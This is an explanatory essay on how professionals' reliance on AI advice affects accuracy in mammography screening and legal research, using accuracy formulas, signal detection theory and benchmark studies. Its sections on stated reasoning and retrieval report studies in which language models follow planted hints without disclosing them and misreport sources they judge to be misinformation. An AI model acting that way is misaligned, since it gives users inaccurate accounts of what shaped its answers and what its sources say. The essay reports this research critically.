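# How professionals' understanding of AI affects the reliability of AI-assisted judgement

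## What makes AI-assisted professional judgement reliable?

In AI-assisted professional judgement, a doctor, judge, lawyer, consultant or other adviser consults an artificial intelligence (AI) system but is responsible for the conclusion. Some of these systems are narrow, built for one task such as scoring a mammogram or estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Others are general-purpose, mainly the large language models behind chatbots, which developers train to predict text and then adjust to answer requests. In both cases the human makes the final decision, but this protects patients and clients only if the human accepts the system's output when it is correct and departs from it when it is wrong.

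Breast screening in Germany is an example of such a decision. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for tests. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at twelve sites could use a viewer with a built-in narrow AI system, Vara MG. If a radiologist marked images as unsuspicious but the software had scored them as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the region outlined, and the radiologist had to either change the reading or let it stand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,233 such alerts among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer.

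They rejected the other 1,156, and when the study appeared nobody knew how many of those rejections were right. A woman who isn't recalled has no further tests, so a missed cancer is found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. Across the whole programme, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, at a similar recall rate. But these overall rates don't show whether radiologists made the right decisions when they faced an alert.

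### Four outcomes

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows an AI system's output. Since the output may be right or wrong, and the person may follow it or not, there are four possible outcomes. For the screening alert they look like this:

| | Radiologist follows the alert | Radiologist rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Appropriate reliance: the cancer comes to light | Under-reliance: the cancer goes unnoticed |
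| **AI wrong** | Over-reliance: a healthy woman's case goes to the conference | Appropriate reliance: the healthy woman hears nothing more |

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without adequate scrutiny, is one cause of over-reliance, but a radiologist can also study a wrong alert carefully and still accept it. The Vara MG software shows its alert after the radiologist's own reading, partly to limit automation bias. But it also tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal", and radiologists can see that tag in the worklist beforehand. Radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 examinations with a normal tag in the group with AI support, and about 23 in the control group. This gap could be due to automation bias, to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in all, or to the radiologists' freedom to choose their viewer case by case.

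To tell whether someone followed advice, we need to know what they would have decided without it, because they might have reached the same decision anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore defines its outcomes by the person's initial decision, so over-reliance means switching from a correct initial decision to wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Every alert in the German programme marks such a disagreement, and the radiologists followed 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, so their level of reliance on the alerts was 48%.

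*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their decision. This procedure yields two useful ratios. When a person is wrong at first and the advice is right, relative AI reliance measures how often they switch to the advice. When a person is right at first and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their own decision. Neither ratio covers cases in which the professional and the system make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to resolve. A measure of reliability has to include these cases because the patient still suffers from the mistake.

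### The arithmetic of accuracy

Such a measure needs only three quantities. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the professional's accuracy in those cases, and *o* the professional's accuracy in the rest. Then

final accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *o*.

In a yes-or-no decision, *a* is the share of right advice that the professional ends up agreeing with, and *o* is the share of wrong advice that the professional overrules. When more than two answers are possible, *o* is usually lower than the share of wrong advice overruled, because a lawyer, for example, may replace a chatbot's bad argument with another bad one.

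Suppose that the AI is right nine times in ten. The table compares four hypothetical professionals, each deciding 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| | *a* | *o* | Final accuracy | Errors where AI was right | Errors where AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90.0% | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 0.98 | 0.20 | 90.2% | 18 | 80 |
| After a blanket warning | 0.90 | 0.50 | 86.0% | 90 | 50 |
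| With better discrimination | 0.97 | 0.50 | 92.3% | 27 | 50 |

With the blanket warning ("AI makes mistakes, so be careful"), the professional catches half of the AI's errors instead of a fifth. But the professional also becomes more suspicious in the 900 cases where the AI was right, which causes 72 new errors, compared with the 30 the warning prevents. Accuracy drops by more than four percentage points, and the warned professional does worse than one who accepts everything unread.

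A change that raises *o* and lowers *a* improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*) × (gain in *o*) exceeds *p* × (loss in *a*), so the gain in *o* must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the loss in *a*. At *p* = 0.9 that multiple is nine, so a loss of 0.08 in *a* would have required a gain of more than 0.72 in *o*, but the warning produced a gain of 0.30. The multiple is three for an AI that is right 75% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. General suspicion therefore does more harm to accuracy as systems improve, even though the errors that remain may be no less serious.

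*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found the same trade-off in actual behaviour, in an experiment comparing an AI that recommends an answer with one that plays devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the underlying AI performed well or badly. The recommender had the opposite effect.

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which is seldom true in a profession. Let *U* be the harm from a wrong decision where the AI was right, and *V* the harm from one where the AI was wrong. The expected harm per case is *p*(1 − *a*)*U* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*V*. For a change to be worthwhile, the gain in *o* must now exceed *p*/(1 − *p*) × *U*/*V* times the loss in *a*. If *V* is three times *U*, the multiple falls from nine to three, and the blanket warning, which raised *o* by 0.30 and lowered *a* by 0.08, becomes worthwhile. The warning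 breaks even when *V* is 2.4 times *U*. If *U* is three times *V*, the multiple rises to 27.

Whether it is worse to follow wrong AI advice or to reject correct advice can vary within a single piece of software. A radiologist who follows a wrong alert sends a healthy woman's case to a conference and may bring her in for tests, while one who follows a wrong "normal" tag misses a cancer. Telling radiologists to be sceptical of the AI makes both decisions more independent, but this may be dangerous for alerts, because wrongly rejecting one means missing a cancer.

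### Discrimination and readiness to accept

How often a professional accepts AI advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. Final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if the person rejects only correct advice, to 100%, if the person rejects only the AI's errors.

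Discrimination is a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias is their general readiness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Correct advice corresponds to the tone, and accepting advice corresponds to the listener saying "yes". In the standard form of the theory, *H* is the share of right advice that a person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and *z* converts each share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and response bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A negative *c* means that the person leans towards accepting advice.

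Applied to the hypothetical professionals above, these formulas show that the warning barely improved the ability to spot errors, with *d′* rising only from 1.21 to 1.28. It mainly changed the threshold for acceptance, moving *c* from −1.45 to −0.64. The professional with better discrimination has a *d′* of 1.88. According to *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral bias works best when human and AI are about equally accurate, but some leaning towards acceptance makes sense when the AI is much stronger.

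Real interfaces can instead make people more ready to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, excluding professional dealers, whether used-car prices were reasonable. The advice came from GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, and the experimenters chose listings so that it was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, a written explanation, or both. Participants with the barest display followed 67.8% of right advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice, while those with the richest display followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. By the accuracy formula, overall accuracy was 61.8% with the barest display (0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438) and 66.9% with the richest.

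Even after that apparent improvement, participants scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. Across the experiment, they introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected when they departed from the advice. The rates imply a *d′* of 0.31 for the barest display and 0.38 for the richest, both very low, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the added information made people more willing to agree without helping them tell good advice from bad. Participants saw the listing and the advice together, so some of the agreement would have occurred without the advice. They were also laypeople, and an experienced car appraiser might have made better use of the separate verdicts.

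Guo and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of payoffs, which lets them account for some errors being worse than others. They compare the real person with two ideal decision-makers. The first sees both the human's own answer and the AI's, and always picks the one with the better expected payoff. The second must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose in which cases to accept it. The reliance loss is the difference in payoff between the two ideals, and it comes from accepting the AI's answer too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the difference in payoff between the second ideal and the real person, and it comes from accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases.

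Guo and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original investigators had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did accept the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so telling them to rely less on the AI would have barely improved their results. The method requires an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved. Guo and colleagues used an upper bound, which can exaggerate the room for improvement, but they report that a more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions.

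Their paper also contains an objection to how most researchers use the four outcomes. Someone who follows advice that was very likely to be right counts as having over-relied if it proves wrong, although any sensible person would have done the same. The objection is sound for a single case, which matters when a court or a medical board reviews one bad decision. But over many cases good and bad luck tend to even out, so persistent differences in *a* and *o* between people who receive the same advice reflect how they use it.

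### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking professionals how much they trust a system does not reliably show how much they rely on it. Recording what they decide with and without the system would show this, but is much harder. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. Reliance means acting on the advice. Raees and Papangelis give reasons why trust and reliance can differ. People may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, in which case it has not changed their decisions. Others distrust a system but rely on it because they have to.

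Trust ratings have a further problem that better questionnaires would not fix. A rating summarises a general impression in one number, while reliability depends on two, *a* and *o*, and on which cases fall under each. At best, the rating tracks how ready people are to accept the AI's output. A training course could raise or lower every participant's trust by a point without changing their discrimination.

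Medical research still relies heavily on self-reported trust. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 57 that measured trust, some by more than one method. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI, and only six checked whether trust matched the system's correctness. The measurements are so uneven that Strong and colleagues decline to say whether clinicians' stated trust is typically higher or lower than their reliance on AI.

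Behavioural measures also have gaps. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and most of the tasks had one correct answer. But a legal memorandum from a language model may contain forty statements, of which thirty-eight are sound, one is misleading and one cites a case that does not exist. A lawyer who accepts the memorandum makes forty decisions at once, and researchers have only begun to work out how to score them.

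### Three kinds of knowledge

If reliability depends mainly on discrimination, professionals need knowledge that helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Three kinds of knowledge might help, and studies and training courses often fail to distinguish between them.

Expertise in the field is knowledge of the subject itself, such as what a malignant mass looks like or what a statute requires. It lets a professional form an independent view and notice when an output conflicts with it. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do well and how they fail. It includes knowing that a language model can produce a convincing reference to a source that does not exist. Tool-specific knowledge is knowledge of how a particular system performs on the tasks the professional uses it for. A person can have any of these without the others. An expert radiologist may never have seen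 the error rates of the software she uses, and a computer scientist who could rebuild that software may be unable to read a mammogram. Mishra and colleagues recorded their participants' expertise in cars separately from their familiarity with AI, but Raees and Papangelis found that experimenters mostly rely on people's own reports to measure their skill with AI.

The formula helps explain why tool-specific knowledge might matter so much. The AI that is right in 90% of cases might be right 97.5% of the time in four fifths of the work and only 60% of the time in the remaining fifth. In the easy cases, extra suspicion improves accuracy only if *o* rises by more than 39 times as much as *a* falls. In the hard cases, it only has to rise by more than 1.5 times as much. A professional who can tell the two kinds of case apart can accept nearly everything in the easy ones (*a* = 0.98, *o* = 0.20)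 and behave as the warned professional did in the hard ones (*a* = 0.90, *o* = 0.50). Overall accuracy is then 91.6%, more than one point higher than without the extra suspicion, whereas applying that suspicion to all the work lowered accuracy by four points.

This calculation assumes that professionals can learn the boundary and act on it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Strasbourg, supplied this kind of knowledge to four radiologists. Each worked through ten sample cases and read a single page on a commercial AI system's accuracy and common failures. They then checked first readings of mammograms that came from either that system or another radiologist. When first readings were equally correct, the odds of a right final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI,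 mainly because the radiologists were quicker to reject its false alarms.

Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms to begin with. The radiologists corrected 63% of its wrong marks on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless masses. They also dismissed 13 marks that had correctly pointed to a cancer. All four had read the page, so the study cannot show how much the page contributed.

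Tool-specific knowledge also goes out of date. The German radiologists learned to interpret the normal tags and alerts before they began using Vara MG. Over the next twenty months, the manufacturer updated the software ten times and replaced its AI models three times.

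## What must a professional know about narrow and general-purpose AI?

A radiologist who uses a mammography tool can learn one set of error rates and apply it to every woman she screens, at least until the manufacturer updates the software. A lawyer who uses a chatbot can't rely on one set, because the error rate changes with the question, the wording and the documents available to the system. The tool-specific knowledge a professional needs therefore differs between narrow and general-purpose systems, and to acquire it she needs to know roughly how each kind produces its output.

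### How a narrow classifier produces a score

A classifier sorts cases into categories. Its developers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as mammograms of women who did or did not turn out to have cancer, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. For a new case, the model computes a score, often between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold that the developer or the hospital chooses. A lower threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms.

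Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a classifier for emergency calls in Copenhagen. One program transcribed the call, and the classifier used the transcript to predict whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected a larger share of cardiac arrests than human dispatchers did, and faster, but a smaller share of its positive results were correct. In a later randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt suggests that poor training, distrust of a tool that gave no reasons, and the number of false alarms may have contributed, though nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts.

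A good classifier can produce many false alarms simply because the condition it looks for is rare. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Suppose that both are 90% and that 2% of the people tested have the condition. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have it, and the test flags 18 of them. The test also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. Only 18 of the 116 positive results are right, or about 15.5%. In general,

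share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of people tested who have the condition. In a specialist clinic where prevalence is 20%, the same test's positive results would be correct 69% of the time. A doctor who moves from the clinic to a screening programme therefore needs to treat the same alert differently, even though the software has not changed.

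The accuracy formula from the previous section shows how much this matters. The test is right in 90% of all cases, but *p* is 0.155 for its positive results and 0.998 for its negative ones. Extra suspicion of a positive result improves accuracy if the gain in *o* is more than 0.18 times the loss in *a*. For a negative result, the gain must be more than 441 times the loss. A positive result can still justify a further test, even though it is probably wrong, if a missed case does much more harm than an unnecessary examination, because a patient with a positive result is almost eight times as likely to have the condition as the average person tested.

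The user also needs to know which population the developers measured the error rates on, and whether the present case resembles the cases in that test. The Copenhagen tool relied on a Danish language model and had limitations with callers who spoke with a dialect or accent or did not speak Danish. An average error rate over all calls would not show this, because most callers speak standard Danish. A score of 0.8 from such a tool means an 80% probability only if about 80% of similar cases with that score turn out to be positive, and a tool that meets this condition in one hospital may fail it in another where the disease is rarer.

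Even a well-tested score reflects only the information that goes into it. The developers of the Copenhagen tool used recordings of emergency calls and no other personal data, so the score could not take account of anything in a patient's medical record. Similarly, if an estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending is based on age and criminal record, it does not reflect a new job or a place in a treatment programme, and the judge has to weigh these separately. But if the judge also treats the defendant's youth as a sign of risk, it is counted twice. The judge needs to know the inputs to avoid overlooking some facts and double-counting others.

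### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, which developers adjust during training on a very large collection of text.

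A model built in this way can reproduce a lot of accurate information and solve problems that weren't in its training text, but it doesn't store the information as separate records that a user could look up. If a lawyer searches a case database for a judgment that doesn't exist, the database returns nothing. If she asks a chatbot with no search function for the same judgment, the model may generate a name, a date and a summary, because these are what usually follow such a request. Asking the chatbot whether the case is real doesn't solve the problem, because the reply comes from the same kind of calculation.

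Fluency is weak evidence that a language model's output is true. A person who writes precisely about the reasoning in a court judgment has usually read it, since it would be hard to write that way otherwise, but a language model can write as precisely about an invented judgment as about a real one.

A language model has no single error rate because it performs many different tasks. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports the results of an annotator's check of every reference to a law or precedent in models' answers to the exam's writing task. The annotator marked 66.9% of the references to precedents as hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of the references to laws. Both figures include real sources that the models had misquoted. A lawyer who tested such a model on statutes and then used it for case law would get far more errors than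 she expected.

A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six mostly small models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini answered that the doctors would find a low level of parathyroid hormone. The researchers had the question reworded in three ways that kept the clinical content the same, and for one version the model chose a chromosome deletion instead. Across all the questions, GPT-4o-mini kept its answer after 84% of rewordings, while OpenBioLLM, a small model specialised in biomedicine, did so after only 49%.

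The competence of these models is uneven. A language model's good answer to a difficult legal question doesn't show that the model can answer an easy one, or that it will indicate when a question is outside its competence, though we would normally expect both of a person. The answer is evidence about similar questions with similar wording, and the user has to find out how different a question can be before that evidence stops applying.

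### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Many chatbots write out reasoning before they answer or add an explanation afterwards. Writing the reasoning first can improve the answer, because each new token depends on all the text so far. But the text is only part of the computation, and it can leave out something that determined the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is correct.

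Experimenters can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking the model a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they know one cause of the new answer and can check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. When the experimenters added a line that named a wrong option as the correct one, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

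A doctor who includes her suspected diagnosis in a question could therefore receive an argument for it with no sign that her suspicion influenced the answer. The risk is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the hints stated flatly which option was correct, and a doctor would usually be more tentative. The researchers also used software to find where the explanations mentioned the hints, and it may have missed subtle mentions.

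Models vary widely in how often they disclose such influences. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave several kinds of hint to twelve reasoning models whose developers had published the model files. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. Young cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's data, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer will often miss an influence that the reasoning mentions.

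*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, not just on questions with planted hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length before answering reasoned more faithfully, but not perfectly.

Other researchers remove something the model cited and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Bolla and colleagues asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer, deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In the case of the newborn, deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial abnormalities did not.

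These results are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear. A doctor who lists five signs of pneumonia would usually keep the diagnosis if one of them were missing from the notes, and this wouldn't make her explanation false. Redundant evidence may also explain why deletions changed fewer correct answers than incorrect ones (21% against 40%) in the study by Bolla and colleagues. They suspect that the models reached many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalised them afterwards, but an easy case may contain several clues that are each enough to settle the answer. Conversely, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, a change in the answer doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The hint experiments are more convincing because the experimenters know what changed the answer.

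It's also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small models at each step of a solution, mostly in mathematics, and had them continue from there 50 times. They used the share of continuations that reached the original answer to measure how much each step had contributed. In one geometry solution, two steps looked like routine checks for a mistake, but the first made no difference and the second raised the chance of reaching the answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models were then asked to pick out the important steps. The more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. The study did not test human readers.

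A lawyer who wants to know whether a model's argument is valid can check each step against the statute, and it makes no difference whether those steps produced the model's answer. Faithfulness matters when she treats the explanation as evidence of something else, for example that the model took account of an unusual fact the explanation mentions. In that case, the explanation can't replace a test, such as changing the fact and asking again in a new conversation.

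Asking a second model is a limited check on the first model's answer. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. They conclude that such agreement is weak support. This may be surprising, because two doctors who reach the same diagnosis from different signs would normally strengthen each other's conclusion. Whether agreement between models is informative depends on how often they make the same mistakes, and the overlap in their stated reasons doesn't measure that.

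### What retrieval adds and what it leaves unsolved

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents to work from, so that it does not have to rely on its training alone. The usual process is:

1. The provider divides a collection, such as a body of statutes, into short passages.
2. Software indexes the passages by their words, by a numerical representation of their meaning, or by both.
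3. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index and selects the passages that match best.
4. The software puts these passages into the model's input together with the question.
5. The model generates an answer from this input, usually with references to the passages.

Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* reports that the legal products Google and Anthropic launched in 2026 connect to outside legal databases in a similar way. This makes the model less likely to invent sources, because it can draw on real ones, and it lets the user open and read those sources.

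But the search can miss the relevant passage, and the model can misread a passage that the search finds. Both happened when Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked commercial tools which American states allow the government to deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Lexis+ AI left out Alabama, which allows it. Westlaw AI wrongly included Alaska, citing real but unrelated sections of the state's law. A lawyer who checked only whether those sections existed would have accepted the wrong answer.

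A model may also misreport a source that conflicts with its training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning of three leading models given sources it classes as opposing. In 65.1% of the cases for one of them, a version of Claude Sonnet, the model reasoned that the source was misinformation and then misreported it. This may protect the public from false claims, but a lawyer who asks for a summary of the other side's expert report needs to know what it says, including the parts that are wrong.

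The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of model. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight research systems on questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and a French-language civil code. They counted an answer as faulty if it contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. With GPT-5, 20.1% of answers about the GDPR were faulty when the search matched words, and 36.2% when it matched meaning. For the civil code, the figures were 8.3% and 22.0%. A lawyer who knows only that a research tool uses GPT-5 therefore knows little about how reliable it is.

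Users don't always know whether a tool searches at all. Brinsa's blog post *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose AI tool produced non-existent authorities that ended up in eight court filings. She said she had believed the tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally, but she was mistaken. Her general knowledge that chatbots invent cases would not have helped, because she thought she was using a different kind of tool.

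### Why small error rates add up

Professional documents usually contain many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can make the whole document unreliable. If a memorandum contains *n* citations, each independently right with probability *r*, then all of them are right with probability *r*ⁿ. With 30 citations that are each 98% reliable, this is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. For a 95% chance that all 30 are right, each would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

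The tests by Das and colleagues show the same effect in real answers. For the GPT-5 system with word-based search, only 1.5% of claims about the GDPR were faulty, but an average answer contained 17.9 claims, and 20.1% of answers had at least one faulty claim. This is somewhat lower than the roughly 24% the formula would predict for independent errors, because some errors occurred together. Of the 149 answers, 119 had no faulty claim, 15 had one and 15 had two or more, so a lawyer who finds a mistake in such an answer should keep looking.

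### How often legal research tools are wrong

Tests of legal AI from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which chatbots answered questions about federal court cases, with hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Stanford researchers then tested products that vendors had promoted as a remedy, some with a promise of hallucination-free citations. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) reports that in these 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4 but fell far short of the vendors' claims.

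A later test found much less difference between legal tools and a general chatbot. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It published the results that October as *VLAIR*. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing where they came from. When the products gave an answer, the legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools scored about six points higher for supporting their answers with valid sources. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for practising lawyers who worked without generative AI.

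The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context or judgement. Their overall score may have been lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which sometimes left out elements of the reference answer. The products tested may also not represent the market. Vendors could withdraw before publication, some of the companies tested are Vals AI customers, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted at the time that the market leaders were absent.

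Afane and colleagues tested two of the market leaders on a harder task. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a particular unemployment insurance rule, and checked the answers against a compilation by government lawyers. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. STARA, a research tool built for statutes, was right 83% of the time.

The two commercial tools had similar overall accuracy, so a lawyer could not learn from that figure alone that they failed in different ways. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of the provisions it reported were right. Lexis+ AI was right about 69% of the provisions it reported but found only 29% of those in the key. A lawyer should therefore read every provision that Westlaw AI reports, but when using Lexis+ AI, it is more urgent to search the states it leaves out.

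The comparison with STARA needs some caution, because some of the researchers had helped to build it. They also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. When they checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, many turned out to be provisions that the government lawyers had missed, and its accuracy rose to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the true accuracy of those tools may also be higher than reported.

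These studies support the conclusion that a tool can approach or exceed lawyers' performance on one kind of question and be close to useless on another. They do not form a single trend, because the researchers counted errors differently and tested different tasks: a question about one federal case, a legal research question with a written answer, and a survey of fifty states. A lawyer choosing a tool should look for a test of the kind of work she intends to give it.

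### General-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its range. Such a model shows significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition doesn't require the model to match people at those tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is a more demanding and more contested idea, and a model can be general-purpose without being AGI.

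In 2026 people disagreed about whether the leading models had already reached AGI, partly because they defined it differently. Two people can agree about everything a model has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one looks at results on difficult tests and the other requires dependable work across whole occupations. A professional doesn't need to settle this, because a model could read a contract correctly or misread it whether or not it counts as AGI.

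Claims about AGI usually concern whether a model can do a task, but professionals also need to know how reliably it does it. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If a job consists of five tasks of that length, and success at each is independent, the system completes the whole job about 3% of the time.

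A tool that succeeds half the time can still be useful when its mistakes are easy to find. Half of the provisions that Westlaw's survey tool returned were wrong, but a lawyer could still use the output as a list of places to look, though it would not be safe to send to a client. Even a much higher success rate may not be dependable enough. The GPT-5 system that gave faultless answers about the GDPR roughly 80% of the time would give ten in a row only about 11% of the time, if the answers were independent.

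The opposite mistake is to reject a current model because of old failures. A lawyer who remembers that GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers about federal cases might refuse to use any chatbot, even though ChatGPT scored higher than the lawyers in the Vals AI test. The two tests are too different to show how much the models improved, but the older figure doesn't describe the newer product. This is under-reliance, and it's hard to notice because nobody sees the correct advice the chatbot would have given.

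She could instead test the current version on past questions from her own practice whose answers she has already verified. But a small trial can only reveal high error rates. If a tool answers 20 representative questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 such questions, all answered correctly. A few good answers are therefore weak grounds for relying on a tool in work where errors have serious consequences.

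The right check also depends on the type of error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that hurt the client in ways that are easy to miss. Court records can show that a case does not exist, but it takes legal judgement to recognise that a real case damages the client's position. The table lists what to ask and check for the main types of system.

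| Type of system | Evidence to ask for | Typical failure | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifier | Error rates at the threshold in use, from a population like the user's own, and the base rate there | Mostly false alarms when the condition is rare; more errors on cases unlike those in the test | Form an independent view, look for relevant facts outside the inputs, and confirm a positive result with a further test |
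| Chatbot without search | Recent results for the current version on the same kind of task | Invented facts or sources; an argument for whatever the user suggested | Look up every source elsewhere, and ask the question without suggesting an answer |
| Research tool with retrieval | Which collection it searches, how current that is, and how many answers contain at least one unsupported claim | A real source that does not support the claim; a relevant source that the search missed | Read the cited passage in full and run a separate search for contrary sources |
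| Tool for surveying many jurisdictions | The share of existing provisions it finds and the share of its findings that are right | Long lists with many wrong entries, or short lists with many gaps | Read each provision it reports and search some of the jurisdictions it leaves out |

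## Does expertise in one's own field protect against wrong AI advice?

Most of the checks in the table above need someone who knows the subject. Experience in a field gives professionals a good deal of protection against an AI system's mistakes, but even specialists follow some wrong advice. The best evidence comes from radiology, where researchers have compared readers at several levels of experience.

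### Experienced and inexperienced radiologists

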